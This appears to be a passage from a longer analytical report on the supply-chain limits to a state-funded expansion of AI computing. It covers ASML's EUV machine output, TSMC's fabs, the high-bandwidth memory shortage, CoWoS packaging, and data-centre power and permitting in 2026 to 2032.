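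In April 2026, Fouquet promised that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". In October, he said that the planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand. ASML is now considering perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, on top of the 110, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Larger increases need more space. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September. ASML does not expect the first part to open before 2029.

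Fouquet also said in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not holding it back. If so, the mirrors limit production less than Patel's account suggests, at least up to about 110 machines a year. Fouquet had reason to reassure the investors he was speaking to, but in 2026 ASML raised its plan from at least 60 machines in April to about 65 in July, which supports his claim.

Given the history of this forecast, no such limit should be treated as fixed. But ASML can gain only once from shortening tests and using floor space better. The total number of machines in use also changes more slowly than yearly output. If ASML's output reached 110 machines in 2028 and then stopped growing, the world would have 730 to 780 machines by the end of 2030, only 4–11% more than the 700 Patel expected.

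### Ways around the shortage of machines

A buyer with unlimited funds could make more use of High-NA machines. ASML reports that chipmakers expect one High-NA exposure to replace three standard ones for some layers. Intel already uses High-NA for some of its processors. TSMC plans to wait until 2030, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for mass production, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). A state could pay TSMC to begin sooner, but TSMC's engineers would still have to adapt their process to the new machines, and ASML would have to find clean-room space to build more of them.

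The buyer could also go back to older chips. Factories can print 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using an older type of machine several times on each fine layer. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second, and an early Blackwell chip performs a little over 1,000 trillion in the same number format, so by this measure about three A100s would replace one Blackwell chip.

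Patel thinks the real loss would be much larger, because a large model runs on many chips at once and they spend much of their time exchanging data. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of that between racks. Less powerful chips have to send more of their data over the slow connections. As evidence, he says Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation when users want quick answers, although its rated speed is only two or three times as high.

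That example also supports the opposing view. Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of factory process, so better design must have produced most of the gain, and engineers could carry part of it over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts that some improvements would transfer, though not all, and he does not rule out a shortage bad enough for companies to try this. It would take more electricity and floor space. The older printing machines are also scarce. ASML expects to ship about 130 of the most advanced non-EUV type in 2026, and its warning for 2027 and 2028 covers these machines too.

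### Why rich suppliers expand cautiously

TSMC does not lack money for more fabs. Its net income in the third quarter of 2026 was about $23.7 billion, according to Observer. Four such quarters would total about $95 billion, about 50% more than the $60–64 billion it planned to invest that year.

Its caution comes more from the risk that demand for a fab's chips will fall. The owner pays for the building and machines before selling any wafers, and still bears most of the cost when they stand idle. Chipmakers have been through several such downturns. Even a good forecast can be wrong within a year. In 2025 ASML expected much lower demand for its advanced non-EUV machines and slowed their production, then had to speed it up again in 2026 when demand recovered.

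The caution also compounds along the supply chain. According to Patel, each supplier plans for somewhat less than its customer asks for, and some plan for only half. Suppose an AI company wants 100 units, and four suppliers in a row each prepare for 90% of the order they receive. The last one prepares for about 66 units (100 × 0.9⁴). The AI company may not know that a parts maker three steps away doubts its forecast.

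A purchase commitment deals with this fear directly. Suppose that a fab costs K, and that it will earn V over its life if demand lasts, which has a probability p. If demand fails, assume that it earns nothing. The company gains on average by building only if

pV > K

Now suppose a government promises to cover a share g of the cost if demand fails. The condition becomes

pV + (1 − p)gK > K

If demand has an even chance of lasting, a company without a guarantee needs a fab that would return more than twice its cost if demand lasts. If the government agrees to cover 80% of the cost if demand fails, a return of 1.2 times the cost is enough. For $60 billion worth of fabs, about a year of TSMC's investment, the government would pay $48 billion if demand failed and nothing if it lasted. The expected cost is $24 billion, a tenth of one year's budget in the Apollo case. The government would probably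 pay less, because a real fab would keep some of its value.

Private buyers have already shown that commitments can secure supply. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary processors because it trusts that market to grow steadily. Nvidia still got most of the 3-nanometre output, largely because it placed non-cancellable orders earlier than Google and Amazon did. ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen calls "enough to hurt" a customer who cancels.

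Nvidia and the AI companies already make long commitments, so a state guarantee would add less than it would have a few years ago. The state could do more for companies further down the supply chain, which see these commitments only as somewhat larger orders from their own customers. It could also cover years beyond the end of private contracts, and pay suppliers to keep spare capacity that no private buyer would pay for.

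According to The Korea Times, ASML is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030 because it does not want the first few customers to buy everything. A government that committed in 2027 could therefore still influence how many machines ASML builds for those years.

### What TSMC and Musk are building

TSMC is expanding faster than ever before. It has nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants under way, 13 of them in Taiwan. A new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027. The second Arizona fab should follow later that year, and another Tainan fab and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work, and expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips to more than double in 2027, according to NOWnews. In October Wei said the company had sent teams to Texas to look at possible sites.

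TSMC invested roughly $100 billion over the three years before 2026. It has not given a figure for 2027, but Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion, UBS expects $90 billion, and the average analyst forecast is $75 billion, according to Wallstreetcn. If these forecasts are right, TSMC will spend more in 2026 and 2027 together than in the previous three years. But when it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth in October, from slightly over 40% to 44%, it left its investment plan for the year unchanged. Lead times are so long that a company can hardly add machines in the same year in response to a good quarter.

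TSMC said in July that it did not expect a shortage of equipment to limit its expansion, but ASML said in October that it could not meet its customers' demand. Both statements may be true, since TSMC is ASML's largest customer and may get the machines it wants while others wait.

Elon Musk is trying to get around the established chipmakers' caution with Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are developing. When he presented the plan, he complained that the maximum rate at which chipmakers were comfortable expanding was much lower than he would like. Intel has since joined the project, according to van Gerven. Musk hopes for a first test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits that the schedule is very uncertain.

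Terafab's dates already look tight. Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026) reports that Terafab will receive its first EUV machine in mid-2027. Since a new machine takes months to assemble and test, Terafab could hardly have used it for a test chip by June. Dassen said in October that ASML was still working out how large the order would be. Tesla has also cut its planned investment for 2026 from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion, though Observer notes that this does not show a change in Terafab's timetable.

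TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but insists on running any such factory itself, while Musk wants Terafab to operate independently. The disagreement matters for a state programme because Musk can supply money and a willingness to take risks, but TSMC has the engineers who know how to reach a good yield. Without TSMC, Terafab would have to learn much of this on its own. Until ASML can build more EUV machines, any that Terafab buys would also leave fewer for other chipmakers.

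### What each budget could buy by 2028 and by 2032

The Apollo case, the smallest of the three budgets, provides $244 billion a year, nearly four times TSMC's planned investment in 2026 and almost five times ASML's expected sales. It could therefore pay for more fabs and machines than the suppliers could add in the next few years. The larger budgets would help mainly by taking over more of the suppliers' risk and paying for duplicate production lines, some of which might never be needed.

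If a programme started at the beginning of 2027, about 425 EUV machines would be at work in 2028 whatever its budget (about 275 from before 2026, 65 from 2026 and 85 from 2027). ASML had already sold nearly all of its 2027 EUV output by July 2026, and most machines it ships in 2028 will not do much work until 2029. The programme could pay for faster upgrades. Making all 425 machines 5% faster would be equivalent to adding about 21 machines, or chips for about 6 gigawatts a year if all the extra output went to AI. Beyond that, the programme could get more chips in 2028 mainly by outbidding other buyers.

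The size of the budget would matter more by 2032. The table starts from ASML's plan for 110 machines in 2028 and counts every machine delivered by the end of 2031. The growth rates after 2028 are assumptions. ASML's output rose by 48% in 2026, and it plans 30% growth in each of the next two years. To keep growing after that, it will have to build new halls and train more specialists. The last column uses Patel's rate of 3.4 machines per gigawatt and assumes that all the extra machines are used for AI.

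| Budget case | Assumed yearly growth of ASML's output after 2028 | EUV machines at work in 2032 | Extra machines | Extra AI capacity a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10% | 940 | – | – |
| Apollo scale | 15% | 970 | 40 | 11 gigawatts |
| Defence scale | 25% | 1,060 | 120 | 36 gigawatts |
| No limit | 40% | 1,210 | 270 | 80 gigawatts |

In the Apollo case, the state guarantees some additional fabs and the machines for them. In the defence case, it also guarantees the expansion of ASML and its main suppliers. With no funding limit, it pays for second production lines throughout the supply chain and starts them all at once. The extra machines would be newer and faster than the average, so the gains in capacity could be larger than those in the table. But private demand alone might keep ASML growing by more than 10% a year, and a programme would then add less. If ASML sustained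 30% annual growth without state help, it would outgrow even the defence case.

Chipmakers would also need fabs to house the machines. The 36 gigawatts in the defence case would require about 165,000 more wafers of 3-nanometre processors and about 510,000 more wafers of memory every month. Chipmakers would have to start building those fabs by about 2029 to have them running well in 2032.

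## Memory, packaging and chips diverted from other products

Most of the wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity are for memory. Patel counts about 170,000 of them, against 55,000 for the most advanced processors. A programme that paid only for processor fabs would not have enough memory to use the processors it made. Manufacturers also have to join the memory to the processors in a separate step called packaging, which has been another bottleneck.

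### What high-bandwidth memory does

An AI model is too large to fit inside a processor, so the processor keeps fetching parts of it from memory chips beside it. The processor also fetches stored calculations about the text so far, which take up more memory as the text gets longer. When the data arrives too slowly, the processor sits idle.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of the same type of memory chips that phones and computers use, called DRAM. Manufacturers grind the chips thin, stack about 8 to 16 of them, and run thousands of tiny vertical wires through the stack. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, sends 2,048 bits at a time, about 10 billion times a second:

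2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second

According to Patel, ordinary DDR5 memory would deliver only 64 to 128 gigabytes per second through the same 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge, which makes HBM 20 to 40 times as fast. Edge space is limited because a processor die can measure at most 26 by 33 millimetres and also needs room for its links to other chips.

This speed requires more wafers, because an HBM wafer holds only a third to a quarter as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. If all 170,000 wafers were HBM, the same number of bits would fit on about 43,000 to 57,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM. Patel's figure is for all DRAM, so it probably includes some ordinary memory in the servers. Newer processors also carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*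 (2026).

AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead, but Patel thinks most of their computing power would then go to waste. A more promising option is to have each existing chip serve many more requests at once, which makes each answer slower. He estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth this way if users accepted about half the speed. Anthropic doesn't offer this because customers want quick answers. A state programme could accept the delay for some of its research and get more work out of the same memory.

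### The shortage in late 2026

Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew by only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose about 4.5 times and the supply elasticity was about 0.03, far below the earlier table's lowest value of 0.2. The true response was probably somewhat larger, because each wafer that manufacturers switch to HBM yields fewer bits. Even so, nearly all of the extra revenue came from higher prices.

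Memory now takes a large part of AI budgets. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the component cost of leading AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The investment bank Macquarie puts memory at about a third of all spending on AI data centres and expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年*. Ordinary DRAM prices are rising more slowly. The market research firm TrendForce expects contract prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, partly because long-term contracts cap the price of almost half the memory sold, according to MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*.

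Van Gerven reported that in April the manufacturers SK hynix and Micron expected the shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030. By October, SK hynix (2026) expected it to last through 2030. It also says demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta*. SK hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage, but 14 of them have committed their own money through long-term contracts. The company describes its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, which also reports the contracts.

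The shortage goes back to 2023, when memory manufacturers were losing money. According to Patel, they built no new fabs for three to four years and started again only after prices recovered. In March 2026 he expected no significant new fabs until late 2027 or 2028. SK hynix plans to have its M15X fab at full capacity by the end of 2026 and the first phase of its Yongin site in full operation in 2027. It expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden*. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, which saved it the time of constructing a building.

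SK hynix has plenty of money to build more. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter, and it plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $75 billion) to shareholders for 2026. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to pay for its production lines and EUV machines. But the company says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment based on demand and profitability. A government guarantee lasting well into the 2030s could influence that decision.

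In the first year, however, a government would mostly drive up prices. If it spent a third of its budget on memory, as AI data centres generally do, that would be $81 billion in the Apollo case and about $333 billion in the defence case. DRAM manufacturers take in about $770 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. With supply almost fixed and other buyers' spending unchanged, prices would rise by about 10% in the Apollo case and 40% in the defence case.

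### How TSMC expanded packaging

TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC places the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, then mounts the interposer on a larger base, the substrate. The interposer is needed because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the processor and its memory.

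When demand for AI chips took off in 2023, TSMC had enough wafers but too little packaging capacity. Its 5-nanometre lines, which made Nvidia's processors, were running below 70% of capacity because PC and phone sales were weak, according to SemiAnalysis. TSMC then expanded packaging very quickly. The table's figures up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The later figures are forecasts that draw on industry rumours in Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*.

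| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–130,000 |
| During 2027 (forecast) | at least 200,000 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 260,000 |

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. The four leading designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were still using nearly all of it in late 2024 and early 2025. The pressure on packaging then eased, and memory became the tighter limit. This is the clearest recent case of money removing a bottleneck in chip production, though it took about two years.

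TSMC could expand packaging so fast because the work is much simpler than making the chips. Packaging machines take seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to Chen, while chipmakers order the machines for a fab 18 months to two years ahead. Packaging is also cheap, at about 15% of the four designers' component costs in late 2025. That share would be roughly $8 billion of the $52 billion they spent on components that year.

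A government might have sped this up a little by paying for machines before TSMC was sure it needed them. In July 2026, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its next orders among them.

Demand has since caught up again. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Packages are also growing. TSMC's largest interposers in production cover 5.5 times the area of the largest single die, and it plans one with 14 times the die's area for 2028 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*). That package will need about 2.5 times as much interposer as today's largest, so the number of finished packages will grow more slowly than the number of wafers,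 though each package will do more.

Other companies can take some of the packaging work. Intel's EMIB-T method connects the chips through small silicon bridges in the base, without a full interposer. Analysts in Taiwan expect it to provide the equivalent of 15,000–20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000–45,000 in 2028, according to TecnoAndroid.

### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

The quickest way to make more AI chips is to use factory capacity that now serves other products. This was easy until recently. In 2025 the four leading designers used only about 12% of the world's most advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI, so they could outbid phone and PC companies for more. In 2026, AI products take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, and SemiAnalysis expects 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder. (The 12% covers the 3- and 5-nanometre generations together.)

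Taking all the remaining 3-nanometre capacity would have increased AI's supply by about two thirds in 2026, but would add only a sixth in 2027, when just 14% of the capacity is left. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 400,000 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.6 million a year. At that rate, the remaining 14% would be 224,000 wafers, enough for about 4 gigawatts. TSMC will make more in 2027, so the true figure should be somewhat higher. But a buyer could hardly get all of it. Patel says TSMC prefers to keep steadier customers, and AI data centres also need some of the ordinary processors that these customers make.

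The 5-nanometre lines had much more capacity that could be diverted to AI. Even if all of the four designers' AI chips in 2025 came from these lines, about four fifths of the output went to other products. Nvidia's Blackwell processors belong to this generation, so a buyer could order more of them without waiting for a new design. Some of this capacity has since moved to AI or to 3-nanometre production, and the extra processors would still need HBM and packaging. Apple holds most of the newer 2-nanometre capacity in 2026, but AI companies could not use it immediately because designing a chip for that process takes more than a year.

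Memory is harder to divert because each bit of HBM takes as much wafer space as three or four ordinary bits. In March, Patel said that consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand. Diverting half of that consumer share would free at least a quarter of the world's DRAM wafers, but using those wafers for HBM would produce only 6–8% as many bits as the world's DRAM makers produce now.

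Higher prices are already forcing consumers to buy less memory. Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026 and 500–600 million in 2027. Cheap phones, which contain less memory, would account for most of the fall, so memory use would drop less than sales. PC companies are stocking up because they expect the shortage to continue, according to MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*, and their stockpiles keep some memory off the market for now. Diverting chips from cars would help little, since most car chips are made with older processes.

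Existing contracts limit how much memory a new buyer can get. Memory manufacturers have promised up to 70% of their capacity under agreements lasting three to five years (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). AI and cloud companies hold many of these agreements, so buying out those contracts would mostly move memory from one AI project to another.

A government can also redirect chips by law. Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, nearly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for worldwide sales that quarter. New US export controls then closed the Chinese market, and the four American designers used almost all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. Both the controls and the designers' own fast-rising demand contributed to this. Because China is already shut out, the same measure could not free much more HBM.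 The United States ordered its own industry to serve it first in wartime, but it would need the agreement of the governments of Taiwan and South Korea to do the same with TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of their advanced chips there.

### What older factories could add

If present customers gave up every 7-nanometre wafer for AI chips, a year's output would match the computing power of about 4 gigawatts of Rubin processors. Patel's interviewer, who suggested using the 7-nanometre factories for AI, guessed that they make about 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year. By Patel's figures, a Rubin processor does about 16 times as many operations a second as the 7-nanometre A100 in the same number format. Rubin has two large dies and the A100 has one, so a 3-nanometre wafer provides roughly eight times as much computing power as a 7-nanometre one. The 1.8 million wafers would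 therefore match about 225,000 wafers of Rubin chips. The interviewer thought the factories might add 50 or even 100 gigawatts, but old chips do far less work per gigawatt than new ones.

A new 7-nanometre design would narrow this gap. Nvidia built the A100 mainly for 16-bit numbers, while newer chips work with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which need fewer circuits. But comparing raw arithmetic speed leaves out the slow transfers between chips, and weaker chips need more of these transfers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, spread one of its models across 160 processors.

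Designers can avoid some transfers by putting several dies in one package, as Huawei has done with two. Tesla went further with Dojo, a wafer-sized unit of 25 chips, but could not attach HBM to it. Patel says Dojo was excellent for an older type of AI used to recognise images but unsuited to the type used in current language models. Packaging improvements would also help 3-nanometre chips, so they would not close the gap between the two generations.

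Every 7-nanometre AI chip would also need scarce memory and packaging. As long as memory is the binding constraint, it makes more sense to use it with the best available processors. The old factories could not quickly switch to making memory, because that requires different machines.

A government with no spending limit could instead get more performance from each new wafer by running the chips at higher power. AI chips now use about one watt per square millimetre. Patel thinks doubling this might raise performance by only about 20%, and the chips would need more elaborate cooling. This would use electricity inefficiently, but it would add computing power without more wafers.

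## Data centres and electric power

In 2026 some companies received AI chips faster than they could plug them in, and analysts now disagree about whether chips or electricity will limit the growth of AI.

### What a gigawatt site needs

A full rack of Nvidia's GB300 system holds 72 processors and can draw up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. One gigawatt would run about 7,000 of these racks, or about half a million processors. Patel counts only the power that the servers draw. Cooling and electrical losses add another 20–30%, so the whole site needs 1.2 to 1.3 gigawatts.

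A data centre's electricity comes from the grid over a high-voltage line, or from generators on site. Transformers lower the voltage, and other equipment converts the current to the form the racks use. The servers turn nearly all of this energy into heat, so the site also needs pumps and pipes to carry the heat away.

Builders can work on most of these parts at once, so the site's opening date depends on the slowest one. The lead times below are rough figures for the United States in late 2026.

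| Part | Usual lead time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | under a year | more crews, prefabricated sections |
| Large transformers | two to four years | paying for an earlier place in the queue |
| Large gas turbines | three to six years | using smaller engines or fuel cells instead |
| Grid connection for a very large site | two years to more than five | approval from the grid operator and regulators |
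| Long transmission line | about ten years | faster permits, agreement from landowners and states |

### The fastest builds

xAI set the record for speed in 2024, when it turned an idle appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus in about four months. It saved time by using an existing building and running gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Patel credits Musk as the first to power an AI data centre this way. But the first version of Colossus had 100,000 processors and needed only about 150 megawatts.

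Gigawatt sites take longer. Crusoe, a data centre builder, began work in mid-2024 on a campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses and Oracle operates. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had received six of the eight buildings, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle has not confirmed this. If they are the same size as the others, the campus now has about 820 megawatts. People usually describe it as a 1.2-gigawatt site, probably because they include cooling and other equipment.

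The Abilene data centre took almost two and a half years, although its customers were in a great hurry. Amazon expects its projects in western Texas to take two to three years, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026).

### Paying to avoid the wait

The most efficient gas power stations are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use its waste heat to drive a second. Only GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make the large turbines for them. Patel says some people saw the shortage coming, put down deposits on turbines between 2023 and 2025, and can now charge high prices for their places in the queue. A late buyer with enough money can buy one of these places, but some other project then has to wait.

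Companies can also generate power by converting aircraft engines into turbines, or by using the piston engines that drive trucks and ships. Nebius runs ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Bloom Energy sells fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generators, which have orders from data centres for hundreds of gigawatts. Patel expects about half of the data centre capacity added towards the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

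These alternatives cost more. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks buyers could pay up to $3,500 for something they can get sooner. Suppose a site has one gigawatt of servers, needs 25% more for cooling and losses, and keeps 20% of spare generating capacity for breakdowns. It then needs

1 × 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 gigawatts of generators

which cost $2.3 billion at the lower price and $5.3 billion at the higher one. The difference of $3 billion is about 6% of the $50 billion that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs. Since that capacity rents for $10–13 billion a year, the more expensive generators pay for themselves if they let the site open three or four months earlier.

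Small engines also burn more fuel for the same output, but this hardly affects the decision. Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

A site could avoid gas altogether by using solar power. Where panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average, supplying one gigawatt around the clock takes about 5 gigawatts of panels, some 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and a backup for long cloudy periods. The site would need a great deal of land, but no turbines or gas pipeline.

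Money can also attract more workers. About 5,000 people worked at Abilene at the peak, according to Patel's interviewer. The defence-scale budget would pay for about 20 gigawatts of AI capacity a year if the chips were available, and at Abilene's ratio of workers to capacity, those sites would need about 83,000 more workers. The interviewer put the number of electricians in the country at 800,000. Patel expects their wages to double or triple, and thinks builders will save labour by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers with the cooling and wiring already in place. An Amazon manager cited by Infobae says qualified plumbers and electricians are so scarce in western Texas that the company will have to build housing for construction workers.

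### Delays that depend on permission

A grid operator has to check that its lines and power stations can serve a new customer without causing failures elsewhere. Ten years ago this was easy because utilities had spare capacity. Now almost every large new customer requires a grid upgrade, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A contract with a particular power station does not help, because electricity spreads over every connected line and the contract doesn't reserve a route.

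Amazon tried to avoid this by buying a campus next to Talen Energy's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The federal grid regulator rejected Talen's request to send the campus more power directly, after other utilities argued that Amazon would not pay its share of grid costs. Amazon now pays for delivery like any other customer.

Regulators have been more generous to data centres that can cut their use of grid power. In May 2026 Texas approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant in Freestone County, on condition that it can reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. Patel would extend this approach nationwide. The grid has to be large enough for the hottest days of summer, so much of it is idle at other times. He thinks data centres could use another fifth of the grid, or about 200 gigawatts, if there were enough batteries and backup generators for those days.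 That figure is rough and doesn't account for whether power lines reach the places where companies want to build. The batteries are for sale, but Patel admits that getting regulators to agree would not be easy.

On-site power removes the need for a grid connection, but data centres still need permits. After New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline to the site of Oracle's Project Jupiter, the company warned that events outside its control might delay or end the project, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland when local protests led to an environmental review, and permits are holding up a Microsoft project in Michigan. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center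 permits pending ERCOT audit*. A higher budget could pay for quieter equipment or lower local taxes, which may win over some communities, but it cannot guarantee a county board's approval.

### Whether chips or power will set the pace

Patel argued in March 2026 that electricity would not stop the growth of AI in the United States, because many companies can make generators and the supply chains for generators are much simpler than those for chips. He expects chips to be the limit instead. The bank Morgan Stanley, however, warned that American data centres would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, according to Infobae. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists both chips and energy as possible bottlenecks but finds no compelling reason for either to end current trends before 2030. It projects that the power demand of the leading AI systems will grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year.

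The turbine makers' order books look at first like strong evidence against Patel. GE Vernova had contracts and reservations for 122 gigawatts of gas equipment at the end of September, up from 116 three months earlier, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova*. The company expects at least 150 gigawatts by the end of 2027, by which point it would have sold nearly everything it can make through 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Even customers who pay early have to wait. SoftBank has already paid more than half the price of nearly 8 gigawatts of equipment for a site in Ohio, and GE Vernova will ship most of it from 2028 or 2029.

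GE Vernova's prices on new turbine contracts are only 10–20% higher than at the end of 2025, while memory prices have risen about 4.5 times in a year. Developers would probably bid turbine prices up much further if they had no other way to get power. GE Vernova is expanding production to 30 gigawatts a year by 2030. It plans to have about 80% of the necessary factory equipment in place by the end of 2027, and new machines take only six to twelve months to reach their planned output. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, says the company needs no additional capital to meet current demand. Public money would therefore speed up its expansion mainly by reducing the risk of building beyond 30 gigawatts a year.

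Patel's case is weaker for 2030 than for the next two years. He thinks chipmakers could by then supply 200 gigawatts of AI capacity a year, which would need at least 240 gigawatts of electricity. His interviewer recalled a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three large turbine makers' combined output would be 60 gigawatts a year, and they also have to serve ordinary utilities. The rest would have to come from engines, fuel cells, solar power and spare grid capacity, each on a scale that nobody has yet tried. Patel expects each of these sources to reach tens of gigawatts, but most of his evidence is orders, which manufacturers may fill late.

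The delays are hard to interpret because many of the delayed sites were never likely to open. Goldman Sachs thinks that only about half of planned capacity may be built in the near term, according to The Week, but first-time developers are behind almost half of the American projects. Developers often apply for several sites when they want only one. In Texas, requests for new connections rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 474 gigawatts in June 2026, more than five times the state grid's record demand. When the grid operator sorted the queue in September, it put only 66 gigawatts in its top category, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. That is still more than three times what Patel expected companies to add nationwide in 2026.

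Chips in storage are better evidence that power is scarce. Internal Amazon emails from August, which Business Insider reviewed, show that the company expected $5 billion worth of Nvidia racks that month and $3 billion worth in each following month, under a plan to take delivery before its data centres were ready. Some racks went to warehouses because the sites had floor space but not enough electricity, and at least one team had no clear plan for moving them in. Amazon replied that storing hardware near its destination is good practice, and IBTimes UK notes that the emails do not prove that all the racks are idle.

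The quantities in the emails are small. If servers make up about 65% of the cost of AI capacity, as in Alphabet's spending, $5 billion buys servers for roughly 0.15 gigawatts, less than 1% of the 20 gigawatts Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI boom, estimates that $200–300 billion worth of chips are in storage or without power across the industry. That would be six to nine gigawatts, which would be a serious problem, but no company's accounts or inventory figures have confirmed anything so large. Chips can also be idle for other reasons, such as unfinished cooling or badly designed systems, as Singh (2026) explains in *What are dark GPUs*.

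Amazon's stockpile can even support Patel's view. A company would normally wait to buy chips until it could use them, so Amazon may be taking them early because it fears it could not get them later. It may also have signed contracts that oblige it to accept delivery. High rents for chips don't show whether processors or powered buildings are scarce, because customers rent chips that are already running, and a shortage of either would raise rents.

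Memory prices are more useful because manufacturers sell memory before it reaches a data centre. If a lack of electricity were the main limit, buyers would have less reason to bid so much for components they could not switch on. In late 2026, chips look like the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, while power shortages delay particular companies and sites, often by months. Power could become the tighter limit by 2028 if chip output grows faster than regulators approve new connections. A large and growing stock of unused chips, together with falling memory prices, would be a sign that this had happened.

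### What governments can add or take away

The United States already builds AI data centres faster than most countries, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that grid capacity, permits and political opposition are becoming harder obstacles. The government controls some of these. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can order manufacturers to put government contracts first, and can offer suppliers loans and purchase commitments. President Biden authorised its use for transformers in 2022. Priority orders would get a state programme its turbines and transformers sooner, but utilities and private data centres would wait longer for theirs. The loans and purchase commitments could increase total output once factories had expanded, which takes two or three years.

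Building on federal land would reduce the need for local consent, because counties have little say over what the government builds there. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and make federal sites available, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Federal sites still need power, and a single national training run could require several gigawatts. New transmission lines usually cross private land and need approval from the states along the route.

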